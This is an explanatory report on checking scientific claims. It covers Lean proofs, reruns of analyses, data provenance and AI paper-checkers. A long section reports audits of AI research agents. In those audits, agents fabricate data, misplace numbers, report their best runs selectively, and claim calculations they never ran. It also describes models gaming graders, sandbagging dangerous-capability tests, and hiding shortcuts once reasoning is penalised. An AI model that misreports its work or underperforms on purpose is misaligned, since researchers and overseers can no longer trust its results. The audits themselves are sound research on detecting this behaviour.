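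*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, reports 291 corrected misstatements, although reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics read every contribution. At least 83 per cent were errors in translating an accurately worded problem into Lean. These look like honest mistakes, but someone could make the same errors deliberately. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the whole numbers or their operations, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

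Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Sometimes the code does not contain the main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that proves something else, such as an intermediate step. OpenAI had never claimed that this code proved the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

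The best protection against a conveniently worded claim is a statement that other people wrote before the proof existed. Mathematicians confirmed the Jacobian counterexample against a version of the conjecture already in DeepMind's collection, so its discoverers could not choose the wording. A trial registry protects readers in a similar way, by recording what a trial will measure before the results are known.

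A person must also check what the proof assumes. Lean lets an author add any assumption as an axiom, including a false one, or skip a step with the placeholder "sorry". One command lists everything a proof depends on, and the Lean community advises accepting only three standard axioms. Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the Xena blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

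Finally, the kernel may contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it because of a bug. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that it also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the Lean bug. A second checker still helps, since a false proof then has to exploit two different mistakes, but an AI that searches for such mistakes may find both.

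Lean now comes with several more checkers, including one with a formal proof that its method is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker. Users must still trust the compiler that builds the checker and the set theory that its consistency proof assumes. Mathematicians already rely on that kind of set theory, so this assumption adds little.

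### A true theorem with a faulty explanation

A written proof can contain an error even when a formal proof of the same theorem is correct. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted the argument and another AI system, Aristotle, formalized it in Lean. The human authors noticed a gap in the draft only afterwards. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked. The theorem was correct, but anyone who learned the method from the draft would have learned the faulty step too.

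Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) say in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof. This is a good reason to check the written proof separately, but it does not undermine the formal result. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI's formal statement came from DeepMind's collection with only technical changes.

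Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. If they are right, no program can translate every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its formal version.

### Rerunning an analysis

Most scientific papers rest on data, and a proof checker can't establish facts such as how many patients had heart attacks. But if the author shares data and code, a journal can rerun the analysis before publication. The American Economic Association, for example, has a data editor whose team runs authors' code and compares the output with the paper. This catches missing files, undescribed steps and numbers copied wrongly into a table. It also makes it hard to invent a result while sharing genuine data.

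Rerunning the code, however, repeats any mistake in it. Suppose a hospital's file of 200 patients uses 999 for an unknown age. If two patients have that code and the other 198 average 60 years, a program that treats 999 as an age will report an average of 69.4 on every run. An analyst who writes a new program from the paper's description has a better chance of noticing the error.

Neither analyst learns the provenance of the 200 rows, meaning who collected the data, how, and what anyone changed afterwards. Rerunning code would not have revealed the modern lettering in the images behind the retracted paper on post-war Italy.

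The source of data is easiest to check when someone other than the author holds the original data. If a study uses a national census, a sceptic can download the census instead of relying on the author's copy. The census may contain errors, but the people who compiled it had no stake in the author's conclusion.

When the author collected the data, a digital fingerprint can show whether the file was later changed. A standard program computes this fingerprint, a short code, from a file of any size, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code. A team can deposit the code with a journal on the day its trial ends and keep the patients' records private. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code and compare it with the deposited one. Such a deposit would have exposed the South Korean team that changed its patient data between journals. But the code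 proves only that the file existed by a certain date, so it can't reveal whether the data were invented before then.

### Events that are over

A proof can be checked again at any time, but nobody can go back to watch a trial or recount the birds that nested on an island last spring. A replication gives little evidence of the first team's honesty, so a reader who wants to judge the original report needs traces of the event itself. Those traces are stronger evidence when the author could not easily have produced them alone.

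Preregistration gives readers the earliest record of a study, which they can use to check whether the team later switched outcomes. But they must still trust that the team actually collected the data and hadn't seen the data before registering.

Some instruments log an experiment as it happens. A blood analyser, for example, can record the time of each measurement, the settings and the machine's serial number. If a team claims 200 samples but the log shows 60, the team has to explain the difference. To produce a matching log, a fabricator must either alter it, which is harder if the hospital or the manufacturer keeps a copy, or run something through the machine. The log cannot show whose blood was in the tube, so a fabricator could support a made-up study with a genuine log by measuring one volunteer's blood 200 times under different names.

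Witnesses can see what the machine does not record. A colleague who had insisted on accompanying Stapel to one of his schools would probably have found that no experiment was taking place. In the field, two people can count the same birds separately and compare totals only at the end. Dated photographs and preserved specimens let others check which species the observers saw. But a witness sees only part of a study, and readers who were not there have to rely on the witness's word, so a witness with no stake in the result is better than a co-author.

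Site inspectors later compare the reported data with records made for other purposes. If a team invented 10 of its 200 patients, an inspector who looks up 20 at random in the hospital's files has about a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one invented patient. If the team invented all 200, looking up any one of them is enough to find a fake.

An inspector who checks each patient in the trial's data against the hospital's records can find invented patients, but she can't find the three whom the team in the hypothetical heart trial secretly removed. To find those, she must start from the hospital's consent forms or pharmacy records and look for each person in the trial's data. Even then, she must trust the doctor who decided at the bedside whether a patient's chest pain was a heart attack.

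The table orders these kinds of result roughly from least to most trust in the author.

| Kind of result | Cheapest decisive check | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation of a number | Multiply the factors | How the author found them |
| Explicit counterexample | Do the calculation and compare it with the conjecture's wording | How the author found it |
| Formal proof | Run two independent checkers, list the axioms and read the formal statement | Flaws that both checkers miss, and whether the written proof is sound |
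| Analysis of public data | Download the data from their source and repeat the analysis | Errors in the source, and other analyses the author tried |
| Analysis of the author's own data | Rerun the code, then write the analysis afresh | Whether the data are real and complete |
| Clinical trial or laboratory experiment | None for the event itself; the nearest is to compare the data, in both directions, with records the author does not control | Whether those records are true, and anything nobody recorded |
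| Field observation | None for the event itself; the nearest is a separate count by a second observer at the time | Where the observers chose to look, and whether they colluded |

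## How honestly do AI systems report their own research?

An AI research agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans, runs and writes up research with little human involvement. The agents tested so far mostly run their experiments on computers, so they can leave a fuller record than a clinical trial does, including the code they ran, the files of results and often a log of every step. An auditor can check each number in the paper against that record. These audits measure whether the paper agrees with the record, which is narrower than whether the agent was honest. Honesty depends on what an author believes, and nobody can be sure what an agent believes, or whether it believes anything.

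### Four ways to misreport an experiment

Suppose an AI agent has to compare a new program for classifying images with an old one, running each ten times. If the new program crashes and the agent reports that the program classified 84 per cent of the images correctly, the agent has invented a result. If both programs run but the agent reports the old program's score as the new one's, it has attached a real number to the wrong experiment. If it runs the new program fifty times and reports only the best ten runs, it has reported selectively. If it describes ten runs on all the images when its code did nine runs on half of them, it has misdescribed its method.

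An agent can do any of this without intending to deceive. A language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in a text, and in a results table a number is more likely than an admission that the experiment failed. On a long project, an agent may also lose track of what it did earlier, and it can repeat a mistake when it checks its own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Fable 5 that planned to test four variants of a method at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that the work was complete. The program took its list of runs from the faulty schedule, so it reported that 41 out of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started.

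### Invented results

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave AI agents tasks that they could not honestly complete. In one, the agent had to analyse a file of sensor readings that contained nine column headings and no data, so the correct response was to stop and explain the problem. Claude 4.6 Sonnet instead reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibrations and temperatures, named four machines that appeared nowhere in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. All seven models in the study made up data when it was missing, although they did not always hide that they had done so.

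Each model faced 33 such scenarios. Human annotators found misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs, or 15.6 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had one such run, GPT 5.2 had two, and Kimi 2.5 Pro had 12. The study's headline figure of 34.2 per cent also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct, so it is not a rate of dishonesty. Neither figure applies to ordinary research, because every scenario was designed to trap the model.

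Some of the transcripts are hard to explain as confusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate how much advertising raised sales at shops that set their advertising budgets as a share of the previous month's sales. High sales therefore led to high advertising, and advertising may also have raised sales. The model noted this problem in a code comment. It still used a simpler analysis that ignored the problem and reported a return of about 1,099 per cent without any warning, which we would call dishonest in a human author.

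In *FABSCORE*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested papers that AI agents had written without being set a deliberate trap. An AI coding agent lists the numerical results and figures in each paper, compares them with the code and logs, and reruns the code if the comparison is inconclusive. Of the 6,978 claims in 144 papers, it confirmed 50.0 per cent, could not check 28.8 per cent, and classed 21.2 per cent as fabricated.

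The tool's flags are reliable. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 it raised in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6 per cent. Chen and colleagues did not measure its recall, but it appears to miss many fabrications. When they ran the tool on the same papers with Codex instead of Claude Code, the experts confirmed 270 fabrications. If both versions divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude Code version, which produced the main results, found at most about half of the fabrications.

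But FabScore counts any mismatch between paper and code as a fabrication, including a wrongly programmed formula, which may be an honest mistake. In about 40 per cent of the mismatches, the agent had replaced real data with mock data, or part of an experiment with simulated or fixed values. Those cases, about 8 per cent of all claims, are much closer to fabrication in the usual sense. One paper reported that its method succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time, but its code had added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 and never measured success.

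| Source of papers | Year | Papers with at least one mismatch | Claims that mismatched | Claims that FabScore could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 13 of 30 | 14% | 4% |
| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 15 of 30 | 51% | 7% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 16 of 27 | 12% | 69% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 22 of 27 | 54% | 17% |
| FARS | 2026 | 3 of 30 | 0.4% | 2% |

Agents4Science was a conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, though people also contributed. Its accepted papers look much more honest than its rejected ones, but FabScore could not check most of their claims. Missing files are a common obstacle to checking. Another project, *AutoSOTA*, released 188 repositories written by research agents. *Beyond the Text* (2026) had to exclude 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable and 10 because there was no code.

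Agents invent steps as well as numbers. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) documents ten cases in which a model said it had run a calculation when it had not. The researchers searched for particular wordings, so they could show that this happens but not how often. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an author reports that Claude Fable 5, while helping with the paper, supplied accurate tables but also made three unsupported claims about the paper. When the author checked, the model replied that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the claims.

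### Real numbers in the wrong place

Lee and colleagues ran one of the largest of these audits in 2026. They asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose 15 follow-up studies to existing papers, and had nine agents attempt each one. They told the agents in advance that every number had to match an entry in the agents' logs. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed the integrity check, many in more than one way. In 90, the paper did not match the code; in 85, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed to have finished work it had not done.

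The test was strict because a single failed item failed the whole paper. Each paper had about 18 items, and an agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each one would pass all 18 only 15 per cent of the time. Overall, the agents failed about 20 per cent of the items. Many failures were also small. One agent reported 400 rounds of training when its logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when it had run nine.

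Agents also depart from their own plans. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined 39 papers from each of three agents and found a mismatch between plan and execution in 17.9 per cent of Claude Code's papers, 20.5 per cent of Codex's and 33.3 per cent of Kimi Code's. These rates are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues, because an agent that changes its plan can still report honestly what it did.

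Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used the same 135 papers to study where the unsupported numbers came from. They sampled 211 results from 18 papers and looked for each one in the agent's files. They found that 53 lacked proper support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the files but belonged to something else, and in the other six it was missing altogether. One paper gave the older method's score as the new method's, and another reported the result of a single run as an average of three.

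Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that most unsupported numbers are misplaced, not invented. They may be right, but the agents' files contain so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance. When the team slightly altered reported numbers to make them wrong, about 88 per cent of the altered numbers also appeared somewhere in the files, almost the same as the share of unsupported numbers they classed as misplaced (47 of 53, or 89 per cent). Some matches, such as the older method's score, fit too well to be coincidences, but others could be, such as a figure for extra computing steps that matched only a time in seconds.

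Copying errors and invented results need different fixes. An agent that copies numbers into the wrong row would make fewer mistakes if software filled in its tables directly from the result files. That would not help if the agent had invented the values in those files.

### Choices that the paper leaves out

Selective reporting is harder to see, because every number in the paper can be real and correctly labelled. Suppose a new method and an old one both score 80 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between runs. An agent that runs the new method 20 times and reports only the best run will report about 81.9 per cent on average.

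In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this hidden flaw and three others: choosing easy tests, using the test data during training, and picking a flattering measure of success. They invented a task that neither system could have seen before, in which a program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

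Both systems chose which experiments to report partly by how well they had done on the test data, even when their other results were weak. This has the same effect as reporting the best of 20 runs. Both also sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data they had received, without mentioning it in the paper. Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to decide whether papers contained such flaws. It was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, and 74 per cent when also given the logs and code.

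Newer agents can do the same. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers removed the improper selection. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, agents failed only about 5 per cent of the items on selective reporting.

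### Agents that dropped attractive claims

The best evidence of good conduct comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the research question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented anything to make its conclusion more appealing.

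Both agents gave up their initial, more appealing claims when the evidence went against them, although seven of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to pick out favourable results. One agent dropped its planned main finding after an early test showed no effect. It later gave a rival method the same amount of training as its own and published the unwelcome result in place of its headline claim. The other agent got a result that seemed to overturn its negative conclusion, but it checked the statistics and found a mistake. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

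The main agents delegated some work to subagents, and the researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check this work, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

The papers reported negative results honestly but were not good, and the original authors rejected both. One of them, David Africa, thought the results were "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The other reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no such signal existed. Two case studies can't establish how often AI systems report honestly, and the agents knew that reviewers would grade them.

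Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers. That seems to conflict with these findings, but Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any unsupported number, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a paper more persuasive. An agent could easily be willing to report bad news but careless about copying numbers. The instruction to double-check may also have helped.

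Other audits suggest that agents avoid some well-known forms of cheating. None of the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested used test data improperly or reported only flattering measures. Luo and colleagues also found no deliberate misuse of measures, and the two systems they examined did not favour tests on which the systems' own methods did well. Lee and colleagues found that only two of 135 papers presented results as computed when they had been typed directly into the code.

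### How training can reward the appearance of success

Developers train many models by having them attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to do more of what scored well. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false report scores as well as a true one. Suppose a grader gives one point for a report of success and nothing for an admission of failure, and detects 30 per cent of false claims. An agent whose experiment has failed averages 0.7 points if it claims success and zero if it tells the truth. For the truth to score higher, the grader would have to deduct more than 2.3 points for each false claim it detected.

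AI graders can reward invented evidence. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report by DeepSeek V4 Pro on two historical texts. The agent wrote that it had checked its conclusions against a catalogue of 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. No such catalogue existed, and the code contained only 10 features for the first text and 11 for the second, which the agent had scored itself. An AI judge that did not compare the report with the code gave it full marks. This happened in an evaluation, but training a model with the same judge would have reinforced inventing evidence.

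Punishing misconduct can encourage concealment if the punishment falls on admitting it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

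The Google run involved reasoning rather than research papers, but papers may well have the same problem. If a grader marks a paper down for reporting three failed experiments, the agent learns to leave them out. Human authors face a similar temptation when journals prefer positive results.

Instructions also affect how honestly agents report their work. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6 to 3.2 per cent. The agents made up data just as often, but they usually admitted it. Yang and colleagues blame training for the remaining tendency to produce something no matter what. That is plausible, but they compared different instructions and did not test different ways of training.

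Developers disclose some of this behaviour themselves. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases to game its grading during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities, another way a model can mislead its developers. But system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, can omit relevant research. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

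### Are newer models more honest?

The audit by Lee and colleagues allows the fairest comparison, because all nine agents had the same tasks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues later wrote a program that tries to trace each number in a paper to the right result. It misses many traceable numbers, so the figures in the table's last column are minimums.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity item | Integrity items passed | Numbers traced to the right result |
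|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 67% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 15 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 60% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 15 | 57% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 15 | 54% | 17% |

GPT-6 Astra passed more integrity items than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed many more than the two earlier Opus models. However, Opus 5 passed fewer than Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 scored far lower on whether its numbers could be traced than on the integrity items. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest this gap arose because the judge looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, which Opus 5.5 usually got right.

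GPT-6 Astra was the judge, so it graded its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The pass rate therefore depends on the judge, but both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents, so self-preference is unlikely to explain those agents' whole lead.

FabScore's results also favour the newest system, FARS, which had mismatches in only 0.4 per cent of its claims. Yang and colleagues report that FARS once produced 100 papers in 228 hours, so slow work doesn't explain its accuracy. However, the systems in that comparison worked on different tasks, and some started from human-written code. Newer agents probably report more faithfully on the whole, but a reader can't assume that a particular new model will.

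These rates are not directly comparable with the 2 per cent of scientists who admitted in surveys to having fabricated, falsified or modified data. The survey figure counts people who admitted to misconduct at any point in their careers, while the audits count mismatches in papers, including accidental ones. FabScore found at least one mismatch in 69 of 144 AI-written papers, or 48 per cent, and statcheck, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues note, found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of the psychology papers it examined. This similarity means little because statcheck doesn't check a paper's code.

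The closest figure for human research comes from the SCORE project, in which analysts with the original data and code precisely reproduced 77 per cent of results in the social and behavioural sciences. FabScore confirmed about 70 per cent of the claims it could check, but it also checked for mismatches between the described method and the code, which rerunning the code would not reveal. A fair comparison would run FabScore on human-written papers from the same field, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

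## Can AI make checking cheap enough to replace trust?

Most papers go unchecked because checking takes skilled people hours or days that nobody pays them for. A language model can read a paper for a few cents. If it also found most of what was wrong, every paper could get a close reading, and readers would need to trust authors less.

### How many errors AI checkers find

Researchers test AI checkers much as the *BMJ* tested its reviewers, by giving them papers with known errors and counting how many they find. Some tests use mistakes that real authors made. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents one called SPOT, a collection of 83 recent papers with 91 errors that their authors had admitted. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) uses 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a critical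 mistake. Those 245 came from arXiv, a website where researchers post work without waiting for peer review.

Other tests use planted errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two AI models to rewrite passages in machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. In *SciReview* (2026), experts planted the errors themselves. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics, and compared programs that lead a model through a paper step by step. The newest test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), has 357 errors in 30 papers, ranging from typos to abstracts that contradict the paper.

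In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) ran their tool, PAT, on a narrower sample of 29 faulty equations and proofs from SPOT.

| Date | Test | Errors | Best checker | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Son and colleagues (SPOT) | 91 real | o3 | 21.1% |
| June 2025 | Zhang and Abernethy | 245 withdrawn papers | o3 | 50.6%, with five guesses per paper |
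| November 2025 | Xi and colleagues (FLAWS) | 713 planted | GPT-5 | 39.1%, with ten guesses per paper |
| 2026 | *SciReview* | Planted by experts | GPT-5.4 | 62% |
| June 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight subjects | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| June 2026 | Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, from SPOT | PAT | 89.7% |
| November 2026 | Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | Skepthical | 70.6% |
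| November 2026 | Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% |

The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about 30 per cent of the major errors planted for them. The best AI checkers now seem to find more than twice that share, though the comparison is loose because the papers and errors were different. The AI scores are probably already out of date, since none of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation.

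### Why the scores differ so much

The rise from 21.1 to 89.7 per cent on SPOT exaggerates the progress. Google's sample left out duplicated figures, which made up 27 of the 91 errors and which o3 never found, even with four attempts. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6 per cent in 2025 with four attempts. Google's team also used a more lenient grader, and PAT can search the web, where it might find a correction notice. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access for that reason. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without PAT, found 55.2 per cent of the errors in Google's sample in a single reading, which suggests that the underlying models have improved.

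Real errors tend to be harder to find than planted ones because they have already got past the author, and often reviewers too. But people who plant errors can choose how hard they are to find. Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial changes, and *SciReview* used several leading models to select difficult errors. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately included some obvious ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100.

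Errors that led to a retraction or withdrawal are serious, and the author's admission leaves little doubt that they are real. But authors can admit only errors that somebody noticed, so if a checker finds one that nobody had noticed, the test counts it as a false alarm. On SPOT, only 6.1 per cent of o3's alarms matched a known error. Son and colleagues examined some of the others and thought few were real errors, so the true precision was probably not much higher.

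Scores also depend on how many guesses a checker gets and who marks them. On *FLAWS*, GPT-5 located only 19.2 per cent of the errors when it could name three suspect passages instead of ten. Zhang and Abernethy had two AI judges decide whether o3 had found the known error in each PDF. One judge credited o3 with finding 80.4 per cent of the errors and the other with 50.2 per cent. Zhang and Abernethy counted only the cases on which both judges agreed.

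Instructions matter just as much. Zubeldia and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 per cent of the astrophysics errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 37.3 per cent when given 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, improved from 28.8 to 61.0 per cent with similar instructions. Given the short request, it only read each paper and replied, but the detailed instructions led it to write 21 programs to test the papers' numbers and formulas.

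Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers a manuscript cited, but never did. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to read them. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7 per cent of the false citations, while no other system found more than 26.7 per cent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

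### Errors in published papers

AI checkers also find mistakes in papers that have passed peer review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker first looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated totals, then reviewed its list to remove false alarms. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. One paper, for example, described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

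The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 per cent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.6). This figure is rough because the 316 came only from papers in which the checker had reported something important, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

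Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker reported potentially substantive mistakes in 24 to 36 per cent of the papers, depending on the venue. These were mistakes that could affect how readers interpret or reproduce the results. The checker was fairly good at identifying the substantive ones. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as substantive and the human experts marked 86, with 62 marked by both.

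At the NeurIPS conference, reported mistakes rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. These figures are not evidence of dishonesty. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics or formulas, where a careful reader could have found them.

Almost every paper contains some mistake, so asking a model only whether a paper has errors is not much use. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) put this question to three freely downloadable models about articles from eight journals. All three flagged most of the articles as containing "clear errors", and one flagged almost every article. Many of these flags may be correct, but they would not help an editor decide which articles to retract.

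### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers contain an error serious enough to overturn their conclusions. A checker finds 40 per cent of these errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound papers. It flags 20 flawed papers and 95 sound ones, so only 17 per cent of the papers it flags contain a serious error. A pass is also weak evidence that a paper is sound. Of the 885 papers that pass, 30 contain a serious error, so passing lowers the chance of such an error only from 5 to 3.4 per cent.

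If the checker found 80 per cent of the serious errors, 40 of its 135 alarms, or 30 per cent, would be real. Reducing false alarms would make each alarm more reliable. A checker that still found only 40 per cent of the errors but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of sound papers would raise 39 alarms, of which 20, or 51 per cent, would be real. Finding 80 per cent of the errors would do more to make a pass reliable, since only about 1 per cent of the papers that passed would contain a serious error.

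Published false-alarm rates often cannot be used directly in this calculation. Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, report the share of alarms that are false, not the share of sound papers that receive a false alarm. On 15 astrophysics papers without planted errors, Skepthical raised 106 alarms, of which the judges rejected three, or 2.8 per cent. But if those three concerned different papers, the tool wrongly criticised a fifth of the sample. Alarms about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, the judges rejected 30 per cent of them in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

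Few checkers do well when false alarms count heavily against them. On *SciReview*, GPT-5.4's score fell from 62 to 10 per cent when a single false alarm disqualified an attempt, though Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45 per cent. People who used OpenAIReview on papers they chose liked 1.44 of its comments for every one they disliked. They complained most often about false alarms and trivial points.

Running a checker repeatedly finds more errors but gives people more suggestions to read. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10 per cent chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, somebody has to read about 100 suggestions to find, on average, one critical error.

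### Cheaper checks, more papers

AI is making papers easier to write as well as to check. Boboris reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

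Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data is not enough to judge the limit, because submissions might have risen even faster without it. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

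The models Zhang and Abernethy used cost between 3 and 22 cents per paper in June 2025. At those prices, running them once on every paper arXiv received in October 2026 would cost between about $1,400 and $9,100. Having people check the results would cost far more. The best checker, o3, reported 4.8 problems per paper, which would come to about 202,000 for the month. If a person needed ten minutes to assess each one, the work would occupy about 210 people full time for a month. Most of that effort would probably be spent on false alarms, since the two AI judges agreed that a reported problem was real only about 30 per cent of the time.

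Better checkers will reduce this burden, but more submissions will add to it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model by Liu and Tan of how peer review could collapse under the load. Overworked reviewers judge less accurately, which makes acceptance more random. More researchers then submit weak papers, and the reviewers fall further behind. In the model, only reviewers who are better at telling good papers from bad can stop this.

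Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram which found that 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading 2026 conference were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules.

### What reading cannot reveal

An AI reader can't tell from a paper's text whether the authors collected the data. In the invented heart trial, the report would read the same whether or not the 200 patients existed. The tests with real errors mostly leave such problems out. Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers withdrawn because of unreliable raw data or a bug in the code, and Son and colleagues removed errors that could be found only with outside data or code. Their scores are therefore almost no guide to how well AI detects fabrication, apart from pictures copied within a single paper.

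Authors can also run a checker before they submit. Google offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, and PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In a survey, 11.6 per cent of responding authors at STOC, a theory conference, and 35.4 per cent at ICML said PAT had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. The computer scientist Vijay Vazirani said it had found a "subtle though fatal bug" in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. Satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond, but these are real errors that might otherwise have been published.

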